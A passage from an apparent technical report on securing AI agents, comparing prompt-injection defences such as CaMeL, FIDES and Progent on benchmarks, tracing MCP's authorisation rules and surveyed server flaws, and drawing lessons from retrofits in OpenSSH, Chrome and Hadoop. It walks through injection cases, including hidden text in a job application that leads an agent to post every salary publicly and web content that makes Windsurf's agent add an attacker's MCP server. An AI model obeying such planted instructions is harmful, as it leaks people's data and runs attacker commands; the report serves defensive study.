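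*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text output. CaMeL has the same gap. A hostile document can still lead the agent to write a misleading summary, which may do harm if Dana acts on it.

### Test results

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table compares each design with an unprotected agent in the same test.

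| Design | Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 1,598 attacks, GPT-4 | 20.2% before, at most 7.6% after | No loss in a separate test | About twice the time with several apps, 1.85 times the price |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None of the kind it is meant to stop | 84% before, 77% after | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 before, 0 after | 84% before, 50% after | Extra model calls, not measured |
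| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | Little change | Extra model calls to write rules |
| Progent, repeated | Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% before, 4.2% after | 45% before, 27% after | About 15 times the model calls |

These rows don't give a reliable ranking, because the tests used different models and attacks. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with permission systems on a shared benchmark.

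The task completion rate for FIDES is an average that weights the four environments equally. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. They found that FIDES did 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model, but they had turned off the policy checks for that comparison. With GPT-4o and the checks on, completion in banking fell from 98.8% to 52.5%.

FIDES also had an advantage that a real company wouldn't have. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know where the next attack will come from, so it would have to either distrust more of its data, which would probably make more tasks fail, or risk missing a field that an attacker could use.

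Progent's first result is a conservative estimate of its protection, because the test approved every request for more permissions. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Progent also cut the attack success rate on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells agent-security tools, ran the second Progent test with a much weaker model. The security benefit largely held, but the agent completed only about half as many office and Slack tasks as before. That model also wrote the rules, so the losses may be smaller with a better model. The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three environments.

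*AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives more reason for doubt. Its tasks are open-ended, and the data sometimes contain instructions that the agent should follow. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on it. CaMeL and Progent were among the defences tested. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the tests revealed problems with assigning policies and with defences that blocked too much.

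### How much of an agent has to change

| Design | Tools | Data | Planning loop | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Must declare message formats | Separate memory for each app | Replaced with a hub and one model instance per app | Users set permissions |
| CaMeL | Run through the interpreter | Needs source and reader tags | Replaced with written plans | Developers write Python functions |
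| FIDES | Need wrappers that add labels | Needs trust and reader labels | Replaced with a planner that hides text | Developers write rules for types of tool |
| Progent | Unchanged if they use the proxy | No labels | Unchanged | A model drafts rules and people can add fixed ones |

Progent is by far the easiest to add. Shi and colleagues connected it to OpenHands, a coding agent, by changing the addresses where the agent sends its model requests and MCP tool calls. Both pass through Progent's proxy, and the agent's code stays the same. For agents built with LangChain or OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers add a few lines of code. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to about 1% in all three.

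The proxy can't check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never leave the program. Coding agents often have built-in tools for editing files and running commands. Developers can check calls to these tools by adding Progent to the agent's code instead.

CaMeL is much harder to fit around an existing agent. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tested several defences by placing a general-purpose proxy between the agent and its model, but left CaMeL out of one benchmark because it would lose its central protection in that setup. CaMeL's interpreter has to run the plan, so developers can't keep the old planning loop and put CaMeL in front of it.

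Narisetty and colleagues argue that adding checks to existing agents is already solved, at least in prototypes. This is true of checks on tool names and values. Tracking where data came from is harder to add from outside, because a proxy receives the file name in a tool call but no record of how the model produced it. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open question whether a proxy could track data origins without access to the model's internals.

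Labels and policies also need continuing work, because someone has to decide which parts of an email, a database or a colleague's document the agent can trust. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if someone forgets to label untrusted data, the system trusts it. These designs also normally trust whatever the user types. If Dana pasted Priya's whole email into her request, the planning model would treat the supplier's hidden text as part of Dana's instructions.

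### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to separating planning from data is that an agent often can't plan until it has read the data. For example, if a user asks an agent to check her email and add any meetings to her calendar, the agent doesn't know whether to use the calendar until something has read the messages.

Costa and colleagues show how FIDES could handle meeting requests in untrusted emails. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no when asked whether they contain a meeting request. The planning model receives that answer, which is too short to contain a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model puts the meeting details into a fixed format behind a placeholder, and the planning model passes the placeholder to the calendar. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the agent send a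 file. For more complicated tasks, the isolated model could choose from a short list of actions.

This approach suits tasks with a few possible outcomes, but the researchers supported it with a worked example and left restricted answers out of their main test. It works less well when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks many of these tasks because it can't distinguish instructions the user wants followed from those an attacker has added.

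Coding tasks can be just as open-ended. In the earlier auth.ts example, the agent had to read the test results before it knew which files to open. A plan written in advance could include running the tests, but it couldn't specify the repair because nobody had identified the fault yet. The developer could label the project as trusted, which is reasonable for the developer's own code but leaves the agent unprotected when the code comes from a stranger.

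Another option is to ask the user whenever untrusted data would lead to an important action. CaMeL and Progent both allow this. It works if requests are rare and easy to understand, and Progent's 6% figure suggests they can be rare. But users tend to approve almost everything, as they did with Claude Code, so an attacker may only need to make a harmful request look routine.

Better models should reduce some of the losses. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which made better use of the placeholders. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Most published tests used older models, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. However, even a perfect planner can't write a complete plan for a task if the next step depends on text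 the planner isn't allowed to see.

The objection is therefore strongest for general assistants and coding agents. It is weaker for an agent that does the same job many times, such as copying details from invoices into a payment system. The developer knows the steps in advance, and the agent only needs to take amounts and account numbers from the untrusted documents. A policy can then check those values before any payment is made.

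### Use outside research

There is little evidence that mainstream agents have adopted these designs. Wu, Roesner and colleagues worked with LlamaIndex, a widely used agent framework, to offer IsolateGPT as an optional package. Progent's researchers connected it to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands in their own tests, which show that the design can work with those products but not that the companies have adopted it. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of FIDES but don't name a product that uses it.

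Jing and colleagues see both companies and researchers moving towards agents that separate planning from action. IronClaw 1.0 is a released example, and it sends every action through one guard. Such a guard is a natural place to check labels or rules like Progent's. But separating the program that plans from the program that acts isn't enough to keep hostile text out of the plan. The agent also has to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

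## Can access control be added to the tools an agent already uses?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, had no standard method of authorisation when Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Its maintainers added one in March 2025 and have revised it three times since. A remote tool server that follows the latest rules can identify which user a request is for and reject tokens meant for other services. But the rules are optional and don't cover most tools that run on the user's machine. They also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission that its user has.

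### Five versions in under two years

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a company's files. The MCP client is the part of the agent program that connects to the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication and authorisation were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The protocol's transport rules (2024) did advise servers to authenticate all connections, but without a common method, a client couldn't know how to log in to another developer's server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to MCP's origins as a tool for local use.

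The March 2025 version introduced OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the program an access token to send with its requests. The table draws on Zhou and colleagues' history and on the maintainers' lists of changes for March 2025, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

| Version | Main change for clients | Main change for servers that use authorisation |
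|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No common method | No common method |
| March 2025 | Log users in through OAuth | Accept OAuth tokens |
| June 2025 | Name the server that each token is for | Say where to get tokens, and reject those meant for other servers |
| November 2025 | Ask for further permissions when a task needs them | Tell the client which permission is missing |
| July 2026 | Check which authorisation server replied, and keep a separate registration for each | Stop relying on sessions to remember earlier requests |

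Authorisation is still optional under the July 2026 *Authorization* rules, so a server can follow the protocol and accept requests from anyone. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, but that requirement applies only to remote servers that use the standard method.

### What the July 2026 version requires

When a user first connects an agent to a protected remote server, the login works like this:

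1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the details of its authorisation server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server. The preferred method is to give a web address where the client's developers have published its details, including the addresses that may receive login replies.
3. The client opens a browser, and the user logs in and approves the access. The client's request names the MCP server that the token is for.
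4. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. If the reply names the authorisation server, the client checks that it is the one it chose.
5. The client exchanges the code for a token and sends the token with every later request. The MCP server must reject any token that the authorisation server issued for a different service.

In step 3 the client also sends a hash of a new secret, and in step 5 it reveals the secret. This technique, called PKCE, prevents someone who steals only the code from exchanging it for a token.

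The check in step 4 is new. An agent may use many authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client send the attacker a code issued by an honest server. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client would send the attacker its secret too. The new check prevents it only if the honest server includes its name in the reply. The July version recommends including the name but doesn't require it, and a client normally continues if the name is missing and the server never advertised the feature. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory later.

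Client developers must do most of the new authorisation work. For example, if a tool server moves to a different authorisation server, the client must register again rather than reuse its old credentials. Server developers had more to do outside authorisation, because the same version removed sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, expected modest updates for most servers that only look things up. It advised a broader review for remote servers and for those that depend on sessions, browser state or long-running tasks.

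Many developers get these changes through software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for building clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), SDK maintainers had ten weeks to test the final draft, and deprecated features will stay available for at least a year. This makes the move easier, but old and new methods will coexist for some time. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

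### Local servers have their user's permissions

A remote server receives requests over a network, so it can require a token before acting on them. The agent program usually starts a local server as a subprocess, with a command such as "python myapp.py", and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Other programs can't normally send messages through that channel, so the server has little need to check who sent them.

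The greater risk is the server itself, which runs under the user's account with the same ambient authority as any other program the user starts. A local weather tool could read the user's SSH keys, and no token in an MCP message would prevent that. Under the specification, stdio servers should take credentials from their environment instead of following its OAuth rules.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns developers that the SDK's stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A local server has fewer permissions than the agent only if someone enforces that limit separately. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients start these servers in a sandbox with little access to files or the network, but does not require it.

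Some local servers accept HTTP connections instead. A malicious web page can reach an unprotected server through DNS rebinding, as happened with Ray, so these servers do benefit from requiring a token.

### The dispute over local launch

In April 2026, the company OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is a vulnerability. The SDK runs the command it receives, then checks whether the new process behaves like an MCP server. If it doesn't, the SDK reports an error, but the command has already run.

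This is dangerous only when an application lets someone other than its developer supply the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that anyone who could reach an exposed copy of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, could supply a command without logging in. More than 915 copies were on the public internet. Letta AI's web page offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones, so OX's researchers changed a request and ran a command on the company's production machines.

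OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour "an architectural design decision", not a traditional coding error. The company asked Anthropic to make the SDKs either run only commands approved in advance or require developers to set a flag before allowing any others.

Anthropic declined, telling OX that "this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. That post sides with OX and promotes its author's own security gateway, which MCP can run behind. LangChain, whose software also starts local MCP servers, told OX that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input. According to Cantina, notes from a March meeting of MCP's maintainers described the risk as "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The maintainers do require clients with one-click installation to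 show the user the whole command and get approval before running it.

Anthropic is right that code for starting local programs has to start programs. The application's developer can find out whether a command came from a stranger, but the SDK can't. Still, OX found the same mistake in many products, which suggests that the SDK makes it too easy. An explicit flag would add one line of code and make the risk visible to reviewers.

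A list of approved programs would be less reliable. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had one, and OX got past it by using an approved program to run a different command. The same kind of list inside the SDK could fail in the same way, although critics of Anthropic take the Flowise bypass as evidence that application developers can't solve the problem themselves. A safer list would specify each command's exact arguments as well as its name.

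OX's largest figures are weak evidence of how many people are at risk. OX identified more than 7,000 vulnerable public servers, but its total of up to 200,000 is an estimate. Its count of 150 million downloads includes applications that never let a stranger choose the command.

### One powerful credential, two users

Remote servers pose a different access control problem because one server often serves many people. For example, employees' agents at a company might share an MCP server for salary records. The server logs in to the records database with one account that can read everything. Mei, who runs payroll, is allowed to see all salaries, while Tom, an engineer, is allowed to see only his own.

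Tom asks his agent for Mei's salary, and the agent calls the salary tool with her name. The server queries the database using its own account. That account is allowed to read the record, so Tom gets the answer.

The server is a confused deputy, like Triton in the shared-memory attack. *Why MCP security is different* points out that MCP doesn't automatically pass the requesting user's identity to a server. Without authorisation, neither the server nor the database can apply Tom's limits.

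The company can fix this by giving each user's agent a separate token. Tom's might contain:

- User: Tom
- Audience: the salary server
- Permission: read salary records
- Expires: in ten minutes

The server first checks all four. It then needs a second token for the database, and that token should also identify Tom. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the first token, because that token is only for the salary server. With the second token, the database can apply Tom's permissions, so it returns his salary but not Mei's.

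Naming the user keeps Tom's requests separate from Mei's, which a Ray cluster's single token can't do. The audience check protects Mei if she also connects her agent to a malicious calendar server, because the salary server will reject the token her agent gave that server. The expiry time limits how long a thief can use a token copied from a log. MCP's rules require the audience check but only recommend short lifetimes.

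Developers can easily leave out the second token. A server may check Tom's identity correctly and then query the database with its own full-access account, so only the server's code protects Mei's salary. MCP leaves this choice to developers. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports that a review of about 300 official MCP servers found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects. The server for the Apache Doris database verified each user's token and was supposed to check every query, but it still had an SQL injection flaw.

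Removing sessions created another place where users' data can mix. A server that needs to remember an unfinished task now gives the agent an identifier, called a handle, to send back with later calls. If Tom obtained Mei's handle, a server that checks only the handle would let him continue her task. MCP's guidance is to store the task under both the handle and the user's verified identity, so that the handle alone doesn't give access to it.

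An attacker can also exploit a shared server during login. Some MCP servers connect to an outside service, such as a file store, and use one application identity there for all their users. After Mei approves that application once, the file store may save her approval in a browser cookie. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Mei a login link. When she clicks it, the cookie lets her skip the file store's approval page, and the MCP server sends the attacker a code that gives access to Mei's files. To prevent this, the MCP server must get Mei's approval for each new client before it contacts the file store.

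### When the agent misuses a valid token

None of these checks would help if Mei's own agent followed a hostile instruction. Suppose she asks it to summarise job applications, and one contains hidden text telling the agent to look up every salary and post the list in a public ticket. The server would allow the lookup because the agent's token identifies Mei, names the right server, has not expired and includes permission to read salaries. The token proves that the agent is acting for Mei, but not that she wants this particular action.

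Narrow permissions reduce the harm. If Mei had allowed the agent only to read job applications, the salary server would refuse the first request and name the missing permission. The client could then prompt Mei to approve it, giving her a chance to notice the attack. But she might approve it without thinking, as users of coding agents often do.

The server's developers also have to define narrow permissions. If a server doesn't specify which permission a first request needs, MCP clients request every permission the server lists. An agent that only needs to read one folder could receive a token that lets it change all the user's files. To defend against attacks that stay within a user's permissions, developers need data-flow policies like those in CaMeL and FIDES.

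Separate tokens also mean more logins, because each user has to approve each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog, an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization now lets companies grant access centrally through their existing login system. Employees then get access to their approved servers when they first log in. The administrator's choice of permissions matters more under this system, because employees no longer approve each connection themselves.

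### How many public servers check their callers?

Four surveys give some idea of how widely developers have adopted authentication. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports a 2025 analysis by the security company Astrix, and Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports an internet scan. Zhou and colleagues documented their survey most carefully. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) provides the latest count, from the public directory AllMCPs.

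| Published | Sample | No authentication | Static keys or tokens | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,200 open-source server projects | 12% needed no credentials | 53% | 8.5% |
| January 2026 | Internet scan, total not reported | 1,862 servers | Not reported | Not reported |
| May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| December 2026 | 8,774 remote servers in a directory | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |

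The figures don't show that authentication has become rarer. Astrix counted how many published projects needed credentials, but some of those credentials were probably keys that a local server uses to reach an outside service. A server can need such a key whether or not it checks its own callers.

Zhou and colleagues began with 28,715 addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices connected to the internet. They sent each address an MCP greeting and kept those that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers. Scanning can find servers exposed by mistake, whereas a directory mostly contains servers that people want others to use. Both methods miss servers on private networks.

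Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer system, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

A server that uses OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new clients register automatically. Some servers let anyone register a client with any return address, so an attacker could register one that sent login codes to the attacker's website, then persuade a victim to approve it.

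The result probably overstates how common flaws are among all MCP servers with OAuth, because the researchers tested only servers that offered automatic registration and had to exclude 316 because of strict company access controls. The result still supports the maintainers' decision in July to deprecate automatic registration. The replacement proves that a client's published details come from a particular web domain, but not which program on the user's laptop is waiting for the login code, so authorisation servers still have to show the user where the code will go.

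### Routes that avoid the protocol

An MCP server can check only the requests it receives. If Tom's agent can run shell commands and finds the salary database's password in a settings file, it can connect to the database directly. A gateway that approves or records MCP calls would have no record of that connection. Web tools create a similar gap if they let an agent call a service's ordinary web interface with a key it has found.

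An agent can also use its other tools to add an MCP server. OX Security demonstrated this on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hostile web content made the agent edit the file that lists its local MCP servers, and Windsurf then ran the attacker's command without asking the user. Authorisation on the existing servers made no difference, because the attack began with an ordinary file edit.

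The company should therefore enforce Tom's permissions in the database, so that they apply whichever route his agent takes. It can keep the database password on the tool server, or use a credential proxy for tools that the agent runs itself. The file that lists local MCP servers needs the same write protection as the agent's other settings. A firewall can allow only the tool server to connect to the database, so that the agent's shell can't reach the records even with a stolen password.

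## What locks an unisolated design in, and what does leaving it cost?

MCP's maintainers could add authorisation by revising a published protocol that clients and servers already followed. The parts inside a program often have no such protocol between them, only functions and shared data that every part can use. In older software, four things have made this hard to change: internal interfaces that pass complicated data, extensions that need full access, speed gained from sharing, and users who depend on open defaults. Developers have overcome each of them, with work that ranged from about 4,000 lines of code for OpenSSH to five years for Chrome. They also had to keep the software working for existing users, websites and extensions.

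### VM/370 and OpenSSH

VM/370, an IBM system from the 1970s, gave each user what looked like a complete computer of their own. In 1976 the System Development Corporation began rebuilding it around a security kernel, a small central part that enforces the access rules. *A security retrofit of VM/370* (Gold, Linde and colleagues, 1979) described the project a few months before the company demonstrated a preliminary version.

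VM/370 already had a usable boundary. *VM/370 Security* (VanBuer, 1984) explains that a user's operating system could not directly execute an instruction that affected the whole machine. When it tried, VM/370 took control, checked the instruction and then carried it out. Most operating systems execute few such instructions, which limited the slowdown. In principle, developers could strengthen the system below that boundary without asking users to rewrite their programs.

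Work crosses internal boundaries much more often in an inference server than in VM/370. vLLM's scheduler sends work to the GPU workers at every step, and vLLM's developers report that a step can take as little as 5 milliseconds for a small model on an H100. VM/370's users also had no reason to run their work in a shared batch.

OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, is a closer model for splitting an existing program. Its server used to keep full administrator powers throughout each session, so a single bug could give an attacker the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided it into a small "monitor" that keeps those powers and an unprivileged process that handles everything arriving from the network. A login with a password now works like this:

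1. The unprivileged process asks the monitor to sign a value that proves the server's identity. The monitor returns the signature but never the private key.
2. The unprivileged process sends the user's name, and the monitor checks whether that person may log in.
3. It passes on the password, and the monitor replies only that the password is right or wrong.
4. If the password is right, the monitor starts a new process with that user's own permissions.

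The monitor accepts these requests only in this order, and some of them only once. If it receives any other request, it shuts down.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. About two thirds of the code, counting the libraries, now ran without special privileges. The hardest part was the handover in step 4, because the new process needed the exact state of the connection's data compression. They had to write a special memory allocator to pass that state on.

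The credential proxies in Claude Code and similar products resemble the monitor, since they let an agent use a secret without reading it. However, the monitor can reject any request outside the fixed sequence of a login, whereas a coding agent may have a good reason to run almost any command at any time. The comparison with inference servers fails for a different reason, which is that OpenSSH already had a separate process for each connection, while one GPU worker handles requests from many customers.

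### Why cutting a program in two is not enough

A function in an ordinary program can usually rely on the data that another function gives it. After the program is split, the same data may come from a process that an attacker controls. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConfFuzz, which tests for this problem by running a program, altering the data that crosses a proposed boundary and recording any crashes. The tool found 629 distinct flaws across 39 possible splits in 25 popular programs, and only three of the splits had none.

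Several research projects have tried to protect the secret keys in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by putting the code that uses them in a separate compartment. In one version, the isolated encryption function takes three memory addresses from its caller: the text to encrypt, the place to write the result, and the key. An attacker outside the compartment can't read the secret key, but can give its address as the text to encrypt and supply a different, known key. The function then encrypts the secret key and writes the result where the attacker can read and decrypt it.

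The memory protection works throughout this attack, but the isolated function is a confused deputy, as Triton was. To fix it, developers have to make the isolated code record where the valid keys are and prevent them from being treated as text. This changes the interface's design, so adding a few checks to the old one would not be enough.

The number of functions in an interface poorly predicted the number of flaws. In one test of the Apache web server, ConfFuzz found 71 flaws in the interface for add-on modules, which had only one function. That function passes a record with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers to other parts of the server. The three splits where it found no flaws all sent data in only one direction, for instance to a logging library whose replies the program never used.

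The total of 629 mostly measures the work a retrofit would need, because the developers had not prepared these programs for most of the splits. But the researchers also found a flaw in a boundary that Nginx, another web server, had relied on for about a decade. An attacker who had taken over a worker process could corrupt memory in the more powerful master process, although only in a very limited way.

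RLBox, a tool that Mozilla uses to sandbox individual libraries in Firefox, makes some of this work harder to forget. It uses C++ types to check and copy simple values automatically, and the program won't compile until a developer has written checks for the rest. Those checks can still be wrong, and developers may have to rewrite code that RLBox doesn't support. Much of vLLM and SGLang is written in Python, which doesn't enforce types in the same way, so their developers would need another method of making sure the checks are written.

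Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed 61 widely used programs with internal compartments. Developers had chosen the boundaries entirely by hand in all but Firefox's library sandbox, and nearly all the programs had only two or three compartments. Retrofits outnumbered programs designed with compartments from the start, which is encouraging for AI systems, but more than 40 of the 61 came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers specialise in security. The survey also covered only finished work, so it does not show how many attempts failed. At most 56 of the 1,520 Debian Linux programs it considered had compartments.

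### Chrome's five years

Chrome had run web pages in sandboxed processes for about ten years, but pages from different sites could share a process, so an attacker's page could be in the same memory as a frame from the user's bank. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome's developers gave each site its own process.

The main difficulty was that pages often contain frames from other sites, and much of Chrome's code relied on going through all of a page's frames in one process. Searching for a word on a page worked this way, for example. After the change, the main browser process had to collect results from each site's process and combine them, without revealing to one site what the search had found in another. Printing, screen readers and developer tools needed similar changes.

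The work took five years and about 350 contributors, who changed or added some 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. According to Reis (2019), Chrome had more than 5 million lines of C++ in total. Chrome's developers had to revisit almost every feature that dealt with frames, whereas OpenSSH's could collect a few dangerous operations in one place.

Site isolation raised Chrome's median number of page processes from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%, because each process did less work and pages from the same site could share one. The time before a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25%. The developers accepted less protection on phones, where memory is scarcer. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that Chrome isolates all sites on desktop computers but, on Android, only those that users log in to.

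This low memory overhead doesn't apply to inference servers. Chrome could divide its existing work among more processes, and median memory per process fell from 87 MB to 42 MB. A model's weights take up the same memory however many customers use them, so each private server would normally need a full copy.

Site Isolation also needed further repairs after release. Oskov told PortSwigger that the team had fixed ways to bypass it in features such as payments and WebSockets, a type of two-way connection. Even so, reports of flaws that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before the release to two in the six months after. Mozilla followed in May 2021, when it began rolling out its own version in Firefox (The Hacker News, 2021).

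### Extensions that need full access

Chrome's extensions could insert a script into a web page and let that script fetch data from other sites. This weakened Site Isolation, because an attacker who controlled the page's process could send the same requests, and the browser could not tell them from the extension's. Many extensions had permission to access every site, so an attacker on one page could have used them to reach data from any other site.

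Chrome's developers therefore decided that such requests must come from the extension's own process, and they helped extension authors change their code. Mozilla made a more drastic change while splitting Firefox into several processes. In November 2017 it stopped supporting its older type of add-on, which could alter almost any part of the browser. Authors had to rewrite their add-ons for a more limited interface or abandon them.

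Developers design extension interfaces to be fast and flexible, so they give modules direct access to the program's internal data. The Apache result suggests that this access is why extensions cause so much trouble. ConfFuzz found about 5.5 times as many flaws when it treated a Markdown module as hostile as when it treated only the library inside that module as hostile. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that a modular program isn't necessarily easy to divide into compartments.

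This is good advice for agent runtimes. OpenClaw's plug-in hooks run in the same process as its main loop, so a developer may find it easier to isolate a risky parser or command inside a plug-in than to isolate the whole plug-in. A browser extension calls a defined set of functions, and its developers can search for the ones that will change. But some of OpenClaw's skills are only written instructions, so it is harder to predict which ones a new limit will break.

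### Speed gained from sharing

Developers sometimes remove a boundary they have built. Early versions of Windows NT ran the graphics system in a separate compartment, but Lefeuvre and colleagues note that Microsoft dropped the separation in version 4.0 because it was too slow.

OpenSSH avoided this problem because its monitor handles only short requests, and most of the data never crosses the new boundary. An inference server can also keep traffic small between its front end and its engine, since that link carries mostly text and tokens, but not between GPU workers, which exchange large arrays of numbers throughout the computation. The savings from a shared prefix cache are even harder to keep, because the sharing itself leaks information, and switching between compartments faster wouldn't prevent that.

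Hadoop stores and processes large amounts of data on clusters of ordinary machines. Before its developers wrote the security code, they set a limit on how much it could slow Hadoop down. *Hadoop Security Design* (O'Malley, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) required that a standard set of jobs run no more than 3% slower, and this limit shaped the design.

### Hadoop's open clusters

Hadoop used to accept whatever user name a client gave it. Files had owners and permissions, but anyone could claim to be the owner. The machines storing the data didn't check permissions, so anyone who knew the number of a data block could read it. In a talk on Hadoop's security, Becherer (2010) said that two users of a cluster "had to trust each other completely".

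By 2010, Yahoo had 38,000 machines in about 20 Hadoop clusters, with hundreds of employees using them each month. It kept sensitive data on separate clusters, as Ray's developers still recommend. Its developers then added Kerberos, a login system in which a central service gives users tickets that prove who they are. Kerberos alone would have been too slow, because a job might start on 4,000 machines at once and every task would ask the central service for a ticket. The design instead works as follows:

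1. A user logs in through Kerberos and contacts the NameNode, the service that keeps Hadoop's list of files.
2. The NameNode creates a token ID, which includes the user's name and an expiry date, and computes a secret from it: secret = HMAC(master key, token ID).
3. The user's job gives the token ID and the secret to all its tasks.
4. A task sends only the token ID to the NameNode, which computes the secret again and checks that the task knows it.
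5. If the user may read the file, the NameNode issues another token for each block of data. The storage machines can check these tokens without knowing who owns which file.

The NameNode can therefore check thousands of tasks without contacting the central login service. If a malicious task steals the job's token, it can act only as that job's owner and only until the token expires. By contrast, anyone who steals a Ray cluster's shared token gets the same access as everyone else.

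O'Malley (2010), in *Integrating Kerberos into Apache Hadoop*, reports that eight developers added Kerberos to Hadoop in roughly six months, with very few changes to the functions that users' programs called. They did not encrypt stored data or traffic between machines, and they assumed that this traffic would stay on a trusted network.

The comparison with Hadoop makes AI systems look easier to secure than they are, for two reasons. Hadoop's files already had owners, so its developers mainly had to verify users' identities, whereas an entry in vLLM's cache has no owner unless an operator adds a salt. Hadoop jobs also run for minutes or hours, so a short delay at the start hardly matters, but someone waiting for a chatbot may notice it.

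### Users who depend on open defaults

Security in Hadoop had to be optional because some clusters had only one user and existing clusters had to keep working. Yahoo, Hadoop's largest contributor and largest user, needed the protection most, and its employees wrote the code in six months of programming. Other operators had to set up Kerberos themselves and give every user an account. SecurityWeek still describes Hadoop as having Kerberos turned off by default, so each operator has to decide to use it.

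OpenSSH's developers were able to be stricter. In June 2002, Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* reported that version 3.3 had turned on privilege separation by default, and a later note from OpenSSH says it is now mandatory. Administrators needed to create one locked account and one empty directory. Users did not have to change anything, because the messages between their computers and the server stayed the same.

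Chrome's developers couldn't ask every website to change. They wanted to stop a page's process from receiving private files from other sites, such as web pages and JSON data. But many servers wrongly label JavaScript files as web pages, and other sites depend on those files. If Chrome had relied on the labels, it would have blocked 20% of responses. Reis and colleagues instead made it read the start of each file to confirm the label, which cut the figure to less than 1%. This made the protection weaker, because Chrome lets a file through when it can't confirm what it is.

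Ray's staged move to token authentication falls between the Hadoop and OpenSSH approaches. Ray can create a token automatically on one machine, as OpenSSH could turn on its monitor, but an operator still has to copy the token across a larger cluster. In general, a secure default seems easiest to introduce when the software can handle the setup and the people connecting to it don't have to do anything.

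### vLLM replaced its engine for speed

vLLM's move from its V0 engine to V1 is a rare case of an AI system replacing its core while many people were using it. The maintainers' main reason was not security. Contributors had built V0's features separately, and the features had become hard to combine. As GPUs got faster, the time that the ordinary processor spent preparing each step also became a larger share of the total.

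*V1 Engine* and *V0 Sunset & the Distributed Serving Era*, two chapters of an unofficial history of vLLM, help to date the change:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The maintainers proposed V1 |
| October 2024 | They added the first code |
| January 2025 | Users could try V1 by changing one setting |
| By April 2025 | V1 was the default, from version 0.8.0 |
| October 2025 | The maintainers finished removing V0 |

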